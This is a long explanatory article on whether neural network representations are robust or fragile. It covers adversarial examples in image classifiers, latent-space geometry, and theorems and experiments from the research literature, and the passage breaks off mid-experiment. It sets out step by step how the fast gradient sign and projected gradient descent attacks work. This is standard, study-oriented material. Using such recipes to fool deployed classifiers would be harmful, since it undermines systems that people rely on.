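# Are neural network representations robust or fragile? Latent space geometry and adversarial examples

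## What do "robust" and "fragile" mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, from examples rather than following rules that somebody wrote. A network is robust to the extent that it keeps working when something changes, such as the lighting of the photograph, the camera, or some of the numbers inside the network itself. It is fragile if small changes make it fail. Much of the research on both properties is about networks that process images, and two observations about these networks seem to contradict each other.

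An image classifier takes in a picture and gives out a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a classifier labelled correctly and searched by computer for a very small change that would alter the label. They found one for every picture they tried, on all the networks they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set, AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. They called such pictures adversarial examples, a term still used for inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network errs where a person would not.

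The other observation comes from image generators, which turn a list of numbers into a picture. With a generator trained on photographs of faces, we can find the lists that produce two different faces and move from one list to the other in small steps, generating a picture at each step. If the generator is good, the first face gradually turns into the second. The jaw might widen and the hair darken, for example. Although nobody ever photographed the faces in between, they look like photographs of people.

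### Networks, representations and distances

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using adjustable constants called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations, and together they form the network's representation of that input at that layer. A layer with 500 units represents an input as a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space. The latent space is the space of all such points. The term also refers to the space of codes that a generator can turn into pictures.

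An encoder is a network, or a part of one, that maps inputs to points in latent space. A decoder, or generator, maps points in latent space to outputs. A classifier amounts to an encoder with a short final stage that turns the encoder's output into a label. Interpolation means moving from one point in latent space to another in steps and looking at the output at each step, as in the faces example.

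The paper by Szegedy and colleagues that introduced adversarial examples also contained early evidence of orderly representations. Earlier researchers had tried to interpret single units by collecting the images that activate each unit most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions in latent space, each of which mixes many units, and found the collections just as easy to interpret. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. This suggested to them that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in its individual units. They cautioned that such a test covers only images like those in the data and doesn't show how the network behaves on other images.

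A network's inputs are also points in a space. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Changing the image slightly moves this point a short distance, which can be measured in more than one way. The max-pixel norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

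Two changes to an image can have nearly the same Euclidean norm but very different max-pixel norms. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 in the 255 steps that image files normally use. Shifting every value by 8 steps, which is hard to see, gives a max-pixel norm of 8/255, or about 0.03, and a Euclidean norm of about 1.74. Turning only one black pixel white gives almost the same Euclidean norm, 1.73, but a max-pixel norm of 1, which is about 32 times as large. A perturbation budget, the largest change that an attacker may make, is therefore meaningful only when the norm is specified.

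A gradient gives, for each of many adjustable numbers, the rate at which some result rises as that number rises. In training, the adjustable numbers are the network's weights, and the result is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is. The training program repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Davis (2024) points out in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that the same calculation works just as well on the pixels of an image, where it shows an attacker which tiny changes will raise the loss.

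### Three choices behind every claim of robustness

In everyday speech a person or a coffee machine can be robust, full stop. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that for machine learning this way of talking is too loose to test. They define robustness as a relation with four parts. There is a target, the thing that should stay stable; a modifier, the thing that changes; a domain, the range of changes under consideration; and a tolerance, the amount by which the target may move. With T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, T is robust to M if

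d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where "do(M = m)" means that somebody or something sets the modifier to the value m, and d measures how far the target has moved as a result. In practice, anyone who calls a network robust or fragile has made three choices, often without stating them: what changes, how the change comes about, and what has to stay the same.

Tests of robustness usually change the input, but they can also change a network's activations or weights. Szegedy and colleagues also altered the activations, layer by layer, and trained the layers above on the altered values. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, suggests asking whether a network would behave the same if its training examples had arrived in a different order, which would have given it somewhat different weights. A network could do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others.

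Measured robustness depends most on how the input is changed. The change may be random, like static in a picture. It may also come from a difference between training inputs and later inputs, called a distribution shift. Freiesleben and Grote describe a network that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during its development, but could not grade many of the images from a field study in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Finally, an adversary may search the whole budget for the change that does the most damage. Worst-case robustness is correct behaviour under every change within the budget, and average-case robustness is correct behaviour under typical or random changes.

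A network can be robust to random noise but fragile to smaller changes chosen deliberately. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits until it labelled every training image correctly. They then added random noise with an average size of 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network still made no errors on those images. When they chose the changes deliberately, an average size of 0.058 made it mislabel every image.

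Larger networks trained on colour photographs show a similar pattern. RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by robustness, includes an ordinarily trained network as a baseline. The network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, is 94.78%. Its robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried, is zero for a budget of 8/255 in the max-pixel norm. A separate RobustBench ranking covers common corruptions such as blur and noise. The baseline there is presumably the same network, since it has the same design and clean accuracy, and it labels 73.46% of the corrupted images correctly.

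| Network | Change to the image | How the change comes about | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | Noise, average size 0.1 per pixel | Chance | 100% |
| Small digit classifier | Average size 0.058 per pixel | Adversary | 0% |
| Photograph classifier | None | – | 94.78% |
| Photograph classifier | Blur, noise and other corruptions | Imitation of natural damage | 73.46% |
| Photograph classifier | At most 8/255 per value | Adversary | 0% |

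Whether 73% is a pass or a failure depends on the tolerance, which depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote contrast a system that supports clinical decisions, where very little error is acceptable, with a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers, where much more error is acceptable. The right test also depends on the use. They note that resistance to deliberate attack is vital for a self-driving car but irrelevant to an epidemiologist who estimates the spread of a virus.

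Robustness most often requires the label to stay the same, but it can also require the representation to stay the same. These are separate questions, since two images might in principle get different labels while their representations remain close. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) showed that an imperceptible change to one image can make its internal representation mimic that of a different natural image, so the damage is not confined to the final step, where the network assigns a label. In other settings, the output must keep its meaning or simply remain useful. The morphing faces, for example, should change gradually as the code moves and remain plausible throughout. The classifier is therefore tested on whether its label stays constant when an adversary changes the pixels, while the generator is tested on whether its images stay plausible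 when an experimenter moves the latent code along a straight line.

A definition of robustness can also be too strict. Hornischer counts a label as robust at an image if all realistic images within some fixed distance of it get the same label, and as robust overall if this holds wherever the network gives that label. He then assumes that any realistic image can change continuously into any other while staying realistic, much as the generated faces do. If the classifier labels one realistic image "2" and another "7", a chain of realistic images therefore connects them, each within the fixed distance of the next. If "2" is robust overall, the second image in the chain must also be labeled "2", because it is within the fixed distance of the first. The same reasoning applies to each later image, so the last one must be labeled "2" as well, which contradicts its label of "7". Under this assumption,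 a label can be robust overall only if the classifier gives it to every realistic image or to none.

Hornischer calls the assumption about continuous change intuitively plausible but doesn't insist on it, and he proves a more general result that doesn't need it. He also considers weaker definitions. He thinks a definition that lets the margin shrink from image to image is too weak to be worth much, but he sees one that requires only that similar images probably get the same label as a promising start.

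Any useful classifier may have inputs where a tiny change flips the label. A tiny change can also flip how a person reads a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7. Adversarial examples are odd because they lie very close to clear pictures that no person would consider borderline.

### Two readings of the evidence

One reading, the fragility view, is that adversarial examples expose a network's representations as brittle or alien. On this view, learning what a bird is means learning which changes to a picture leave a bird in it and which do not. A classifier that drops the label "bird" after a change no person can see has drawn a different boundary from ours, and its high score on ordinary photographs shows only that the two boundaries agree on such photographs. It may have learned what Davis describes as "a squiggly alien set in imagespace", which includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out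 many obvious birds. Szegedy and colleagues found that many altered pictures also fool networks trained from scratch with other settings or on separate examples, so bad luck in a single training run cannot be the explanation. The inputs that cause these errors are rare, but their rarity offers little protection against a search, whether by a human attacker or by an optimisation process that looks for the highest-scoring input. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, predicted in a 2018 comment reproduced by Davis that training by gradients would keep producing "weird squiggles" of this sort, which a powerful intelligence could find.

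The opposite reading, the continuity view, takes smooth and meaningful latent spaces as evidence that the representations are sound. A generator produces a picture for every point in its latent space, and almost none of those points correspond to a training photograph. Yet the points in between give coherent faces. If the network had only stored the photographs, or learned tricks that happen to work on them, those points would give double exposures or rubbish. The coherent faces suggest that it has learned what makes a face a face, including many regularities that no programmer listed. Davis, passing on an argument from the researcher Katja Grace, remarks that present-day generators do not leave the nostrils off faces. Szegedy and colleagues also found a recognisable theme in each random direction they tried, which fits the continuity view. On this view, adversarial examples are flaws at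 points so unusual that random noise almost never lands on them, and a concept can be sound despite such flaws. John David Pressman argued similarly in a 2025 essay that if changing the words of a prompt makes a generated image change to match, the concepts behind the image must be of at least a certain quality.

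## How can a network be right almost everywhere and wrong next to almost every input?

Szegedy and colleagues ended their paper on adversarial examples by asking why a network that labels new photographs well fails on pictures that look just like them. They tentatively suggested that the errors lie in "pockets", regions so small that ordinary test images almost never land in one, yet so numerous that nearly every image has one close by. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. Fractions take up no length on the number line, so a point chosen at random almost surely misses them all, but every point has fractions arbitrarily close to it.

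Their search method suits this picture. They started with an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean norm that makes the classifier label x + r as l, while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is impractical for a large network, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l). The first term keeps the change small and the second favours the label l. They adjusted the weight c to find the smallest change that still produced that label. Random noise seldom lands on such errors. Even when the noise averaged 1 per pixel, the full distance from black to white, a classifier still got 51% of the barely readable digits right.

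Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the eight layers of AlexNet that have weights, they calculated upper bounds between 2.75 and 11. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, so a tiny change to the pixels could in principle become a huge change at the output. But each bound describes the direction that one layer stretches most, and the next layer need not stretch the result by its own maximum. They pointed out that large bounds don't prove that adversarial examples exist, though small enough bounds would rule them out.

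One of their results doesn't fit the pocket explanation well. They also attacked a classifier with no hidden layers, which separates each pair of digits by a flat boundary and so has no room for pockets. An average change of 0.062 per pixel was enough to make it mislabel every training image. Their deep networks needed about the same change, so whatever made them easy to fool was also present in a much simpler classifier.

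### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has very many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in its output.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. The total is its score, and the sign of the score decides between two labels. If an attacker adds a change η to the image x, the score becomes

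w·x + w·η,

where w is the list of weights and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and summing. Suppose the budget lets the attacker move each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any one pixel remains ε however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with n.

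A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If a linear classifier gives each value a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then moving every value by one brightness step, 1/255, in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds in favour of "bird", this cuts the classifier's confidence in "bird" from 95% to 5%.

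If a coin toss decides the sign of each value's change instead, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The sum of n independent changes of equal size and random sign is typically the size of one change times the square root of n. Here that is 388 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015, which would move a confidence of 95% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The random and chosen perturbations have the same max-pixel norm, 1/255, and the same Euclidean norm, about 1.5. They differ only in direction, but the chosen one shifts the score 388 times as far as a typical random one, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. Random noise has practically no chance of matching it, since even a shift of 1 lies about 66 standard deviations from the average.

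The arithmetic leaves out how far the image started from the boundary. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) correctly objects that the budget an attacker needs depends on this distance, so a small budget does not guarantee success against a linear model. A shift of 5.9 flips a score of 3 but not a score of 50, and if the scores of natural images also grew in proportion to n, extra pixels would give the attacker no advantage. We therefore have to measure whether natural images lie close enough to the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with a budget of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. Changes of that size are easy to see, but the pixels in these images are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits.

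### Two attacks that use the gradient

A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss may be close to linear, and the gradient gives the slope for each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs only one gradient calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

1. Run the network on the image x and calculate the loss J(x, y) for the correct label y.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
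3. Move each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The third step keeps only the sign of each slope because the budget allows every value to move by the same amount, so even a pixel with a slight influence is worth moving by the full amount. For a linear classifier, this attack is the most damaging change within the budget.

The method also worked on networks with many layers. With the budget of 0.25, a deep digit classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 on rescaled pixel values produced an error rate of 87.15%. Goodfellow and colleagues also gave an example in which changing each pixel value by one brightness step altered the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a leading photograph classifier.

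If the loss bends between x and x′, a single long step can miss the worst point. The stronger attack therefore takes many short steps and checks the slope again after each one. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits an early version to Kurakin and colleagues, who wanted to attack networks that receive their images through a camera. The version in general use today, projected gradient descent, follows Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

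1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Under the max-pixel norm, this means that any value now more than ε from its original goes back to exactly ε away. Values below 0 or above 1 return to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often between 20 and 100 times.
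5. Start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y))), where Π stands for the projection.

This search could easily get stuck, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at peaks far apart from one another, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes theirs as the standard benchmark attack. The attack can prove that an error exists within a certain distance, but it can't rule one out, because finding the nearest error exactly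 is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. This limitation affects every measurement below.

### Are networks really that linear?

The success of the one-step attack supports the linear explanation, and Goodfellow and colleagues also tested it more directly. They moved an image of a 4 along the attack direction, well past the usual limit on perturbation size, and recorded the score for each digit. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over long stretches. If errors lay in tiny pockets, the image should have passed in and out of them. They concluded that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches.

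"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes this vulnerability to a design choice that makes networks easier to train. Designers choose units that respond linearly over most of their range, because gradients pass through such units without fading. That linearity also makes the network easy to attack.

Later measurements complicate this account. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions that straight lines from an image pass through. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial example would share a region. They did not, and a line in the attack direction crossed significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind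 the linear explanation. Mądry and colleagues also found that some damaging changes point partly against the gradient at the original image, and that the match with this gradient weakens as the allowed size of the change grows.

These findings refute strict linearity, but not the claim that many small effects add up. A score can still rise at a fairly even rate as the input crosses many regions. The linear explanation shows that adversarial examples don't require an unusual boundary, but it doesn't predict how close the nearest adversarial example will be in a given network. Finding that distance requires measuring where the boundary lies.

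### What errors in random noise reveal about the nearest error

Noise supplies that measurement. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from an image that a classifier labels correctly and added Gaussian noise, which shifts every value by an independent random amount, following a bell curve of standard deviation σ. Suppose the boundary of the correct label is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part follows a bell curve of standard deviation σ too, whatever the number of dimensions. If the boundary is at distance d, the share of noisy copies that end up on the wrong side is p = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

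d = −σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the distance d to the nearest error is 0.23. The noise vector is much longer, because each of the n input values adds about σ² to its squared length. Its typical Euclidean norm is therefore σ√n, which grows with n while d stays the same.

| Number of input values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error | Noise length divided by distance |
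|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 (32-by-32 colour image) | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 150,528 (224-by-224 colour image) | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

In three dimensions, the nearest error is farther away than a typical noisy copy. But by the same formula, a classifier in 150,528 dimensions can withstand 99% of random changes of length 38.8 and still fail under a chosen change of length 0.23. Spread evenly over the image, the chosen change alters each value by less than a sixth of one brightness step.

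Lowering the error rate barely moves the nearest error farther from the clean image. If only one noisy copy in a billion were misclassified, the nearest error would still be just 0.60 away. For that distance to reach 3.9, a tenth of the length of the noise, the error rate would have to fall below one in 10³⁰⁰. A classifier can therefore be right on every noisy image anyone will ever test and still have an error very close to the clean image.

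Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes trained networks. For each test image, they found the amount of noise that produced 1% errors, then used a projected gradient descent attack to search for the nearest error. They tested classifiers of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, including networks trained on noisy images and one trained on attacked images. Most images fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. In one CIFAR-10 case, where the network labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog", the formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.081 and the attack found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at 0.246 and the attack found one at 0.189. But when they allowed any wrong label, the attack found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024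 from the panda. The formula gives the right scale for errors that noise also produces, but other errors can lie much nearer.

Such a network is fragile in the worst-case sense, since an attacker needs to move the image by only 0.23. But a perfectly flat boundary produces both this short distance and the 1% error rate in noise, so the distance is neither a second defect nor a sign of a jagged boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for any classifier that gets a share p of noisy copies wrong, with p below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and no other shape does better. The five networks that Ford and colleagues examined came close to the limit.

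The inequality applies to the noisy copies, though, not to the clean image at their centre. A curved boundary could stay far from the clean image and still pass through the noisy copies around it. Ford and colleagues found such a case in a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. It resisted small deliberate changes but was no more robust to noise.

Two criticisms of the network still hold. First, people cope better with heavy noise than these networks do, so the 1% of errors is a real shortcoming. It is also hard to fix. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images with σ = 0.15, it labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new ones. Second, the formula gives the distance to the nearest error but not its direction, and even a flat boundary can run through image space at an angle that makes no sense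 to a person.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Photographs are hard to use in this kind of research because nobody can define exactly which images count as birds. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, introduced a task whose correct answers are known exactly. Every input is a point in 500 dimensions, either on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the network has to tell which. A perfect solution exists, since any boundary between the two spheres classifies every point correctly.

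A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million different points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent was then used to search for errors, with each step followed by moving the point back onto its own sphere. Any misclassified point it found would therefore be a genuine member of its class, as likely to appear in the data as any other point on that sphere. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

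Every error in this experiment was on the data manifold, the thin part of input space where natural inputs lie. This is evidence against the suggestion that adversarial examples exist only because an attack moves the input off the manifold. The number of dimensions did matter. With fewer than 100, the attack found no errors, though it may have missed some.

A simpler network shows how such errors arise. It squares the inputs, and its boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere given by

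α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation and the α's depend on the weights. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Gilmer and colleagues trained one on a million points. They estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, and yet 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range.

The errors in the coefficients cancel. A random point on a sphere spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the sum depends almost entirely on the average of the α's, and that average was fine. The network misclassifies points with unusually large components along the badly stretched axes, but such points almost never come up by chance. Davis remarks in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a person would not need a million examples to notice that every point is exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre.

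Training did not reliably preserve a correct solution. Gilmer and colleagues started another copy of the simple network with all of its coefficients in the range that gives correct answers. Further training lowered its average loss, but its worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Training minimised the average loss over typical points, and the rare points with high loss hardly affected that average.

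They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this task. If the classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. This is because nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. Errors are as far as possible from other points when they form a cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions, the edge of a cap with 1% of the surface is only about 0.10 above the equator, so the cap is close to nearly every point on the sphere. Even an error rate of one in 10 million allows an average distance of only about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to the limit for their error rates. A network with eight hidden layers and 29 million weights did no better or worse in this respect than the simple one.

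On the spheres, then, even a small error rate implies nearby errors, but the errors are avoidable. With unlimited training data, the simple network learned coefficients that were all in range, and it had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another solution, which links any two points separated by no more than a threshold just above √2. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 apart, so they are linked. Points on the outer sphere are farther from all other points, so they have no links. Moving a point slightly does not change its links, so the classifier is robust.

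Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that their limit explains adversarial examples in real images. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of handwritten digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, although the geometry of the digits would have allowed them to be about five times as far away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the sphere result is "likely not by itself" the explanation of adversarial examples in practice, since real data may have more structure than a uniform sphere.

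### Theorems about every possible classifier

According to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, David Choi suggested at a reading group in November 2014, soon after adversarial examples were discovered, that geometry might explain them. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface, so most points of a class may lie near the edge of the class. In 2018, two groups turned versions of this idea into theorems that apply to any classifier.

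Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that natural images come from a smooth generator. Nature, so to speak, draws a random latent code from a bell-curve distribution in d dimensions and a function g turns it into an image. Smooth means that nearby codes give nearby images. In the simplest case, g has a Lipschitz constant L, so that two codes a distance t apart give images at most Lt apart. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images that a change of length η or less can move to another label is at least

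1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L, this comes to 83%. After Fawzi and colleagues rescale the units, a typical image has a norm of about √d, so if L is much smaller than √d, a change that is small relative to an image's norm can alter the label of most images. The proof uses the same inequality that Ford and colleagues applied to noise, but in the latent space. As in the noise result, classifiers come closest to the bound when their boundaries are flat, here in the latent space.

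The theorem requires the same smoothness that the continuity view treats as a good sign. As in Hornischer's chain of realistic images, any classifier must change its answer somewhere between a cat and a dog. In a smooth space with many dimensions, most images are near a point where the answer changes.

Fawzi and colleagues then compared the limit with actual networks, using a generator with a 100-dimensional latent space. The figures below show how large a change, as a fraction of the image's norm, is enough to alter the label for a quarter of the images. The last column counts only changes that turn the image into another one the generator can produce.

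| Images | Classifier | Any change | Changes to another generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Theoretical limit | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| House numbers | ResNet-101 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | Theoretical limit | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.0002 | 0.0059 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet trained on attacked images | 0.0020 | 0.0083 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network fails at changes about 500 times smaller than the theorem's limit. Part of the gap may come from the limit, which Fawzi and colleagues suspect is too high because they estimated smoothness cautiously. But training on attacked images made the network ten times as robust to unrestricted changes, so geometry did not make the original weakness unavoidable.

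Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without a generator. They treated an image with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube and assumed only that the images of each class are not too crowded together. Let U be the highest density of a class, where 1 would mean that its images are spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube, then a random image of that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

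1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For evenly spread images and ε = 1, this is more than 99.9%, and the formula does not depend on n. The cube of 224-by-224 colour images is 388 from corner to corner, so a distance of 1 is tiny.

The guarantee depends on U, however, and natural images are far from evenly spread. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, which confines photographs to a very small part of the cube. Under the mild assumption that the images of a class fill a box half as wide as the cube in every dimension, U is 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs of this size is about 130, according to the figures in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. A change that large could replace the photograph with a different one, so the guarantee doesn't show that small changes can fool a network. The theorem is also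 weak for the max-pixel norm, which most attacks use. Shafahi and colleagues show that the bound for this norm can't be improved much, since some sets in the cube come close to it.

Shafahi and colleagues explored the role of U by enlarging handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions without making the task harder. They proved that the best achievable robustness grows in step with the width of the image. But ordinary training produced classifiers that were easier to fool on the larger digits, so the training, not the dimension, was at fault there. They then compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of input values. Classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without training on attacked images. They attribute this to the greater variety of photographs,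 which spreads them out and lowers U. They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the norm, and nobody knows the distribution of real images.

Another kind of theorem concerns the network and makes no assumption about natural images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, a common design for images, when the weights are random. Because such a network is untrained, its adversarial examples cannot result from badly learned concepts. The mere existence of adversarial examples in a trained network is therefore weak evidence about what that network has learned.

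### Does human vision escape the theorems?

If the theorems hold for every classifier, they hold for people, who also sort images into birds and bicycles. Yet people do not seem to change their minds when somebody alters a photograph imperceptibly, so they appear to be an exception.

Fawzi and colleagues raise this reply themselves and accept its logic. Their theorem assumes that natural images come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space, so if human vision really does withstand all small changes, that assumption must be false. They point out that it could fail, for example, if the generator used a separate function for each class, with a gap between cats and dogs that no gradual path crosses. Images of different classes could then be far apart, and the theorem would no longer imply that artificial networks must be vulnerable to small changes either.

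The other possible answer is that people are less robust than they seem. Nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain, so nobody has attacked one as thoroughly as a network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments in which changes designed to fool specially trained networks also shifted people's judgements, though those changes were much larger than the ones that fool ordinary networks.

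For the generators that Fawzi and colleagues tested, neither way out is needed. Their theorem limits the length of a change, but not how noticeable it is to a person. A tenth of the norm of a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image is a Euclidean distance of about 2.8, more than the 1.74 that comes from shifting every value by 8 brightness steps. People can be fooled by changes of that size, or see them plainly and rightly call the result a different object, without contradicting the theorem. It is harder to explain why ordinary networks misclassify images after changes hundreds of times smaller, in directions where people see no difference. Geometry allows such errors, but the particular directions must come from what the networks learn in training.

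## Do adversarial examples show that networks learn the wrong features?

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that one made for a particular network also fools others. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured how often this happens. Nakkiran used projected gradient descent to alter images so that a CIFAR-10 classifier would give a chosen wrong label, then tested them on a new network of the same design, trained from a different random start. The new network gave the chosen label 52.1% of the time when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, and 82.5% of the time when the whole change could have a Euclidean norm of at most 2.5.

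Both networks had learned from the same photographs, so the cause of the shared errors may lie there.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label, even in new photographs. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything that predicts the label, and an attack works by reversing them.

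Their definitions make this precise for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that over all images its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, which means that the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ. It is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has done the worst to every image, so that the average of

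min y·f(x + δ), over all changes δ within the budget,

is also positive. A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature.

Two features can be equally useful but differ in robustness. Suppose each feature measures how strongly an image contains a fixed pattern of pixels, and that this strength typically varies by s between images. Scaling the variance to 1 means dividing by s, so a change of Euclidean length ε can shift the feature by up to ε/s. An attack can therefore reduce the feature's usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε/s. If ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, a bold pattern with s = 2.5 still has a usefulness of 0.3 after the attack, so the feature is robust. The usefulness of a faint pattern with s = 0.25 falls to −1.5, which means the feature now points to the wrong label. Both features predict the label equally well on unaltered photographs, so ordinary training provides no reason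 to favor the bold one.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether such faint patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else could help:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training photograph, choose a new label. In one version the new label is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so that every dog becomes a "frog" and every frog a "horse".
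3. Attack the photograph until the classifier gives it the new label, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, this changes each value by about two brightness steps.
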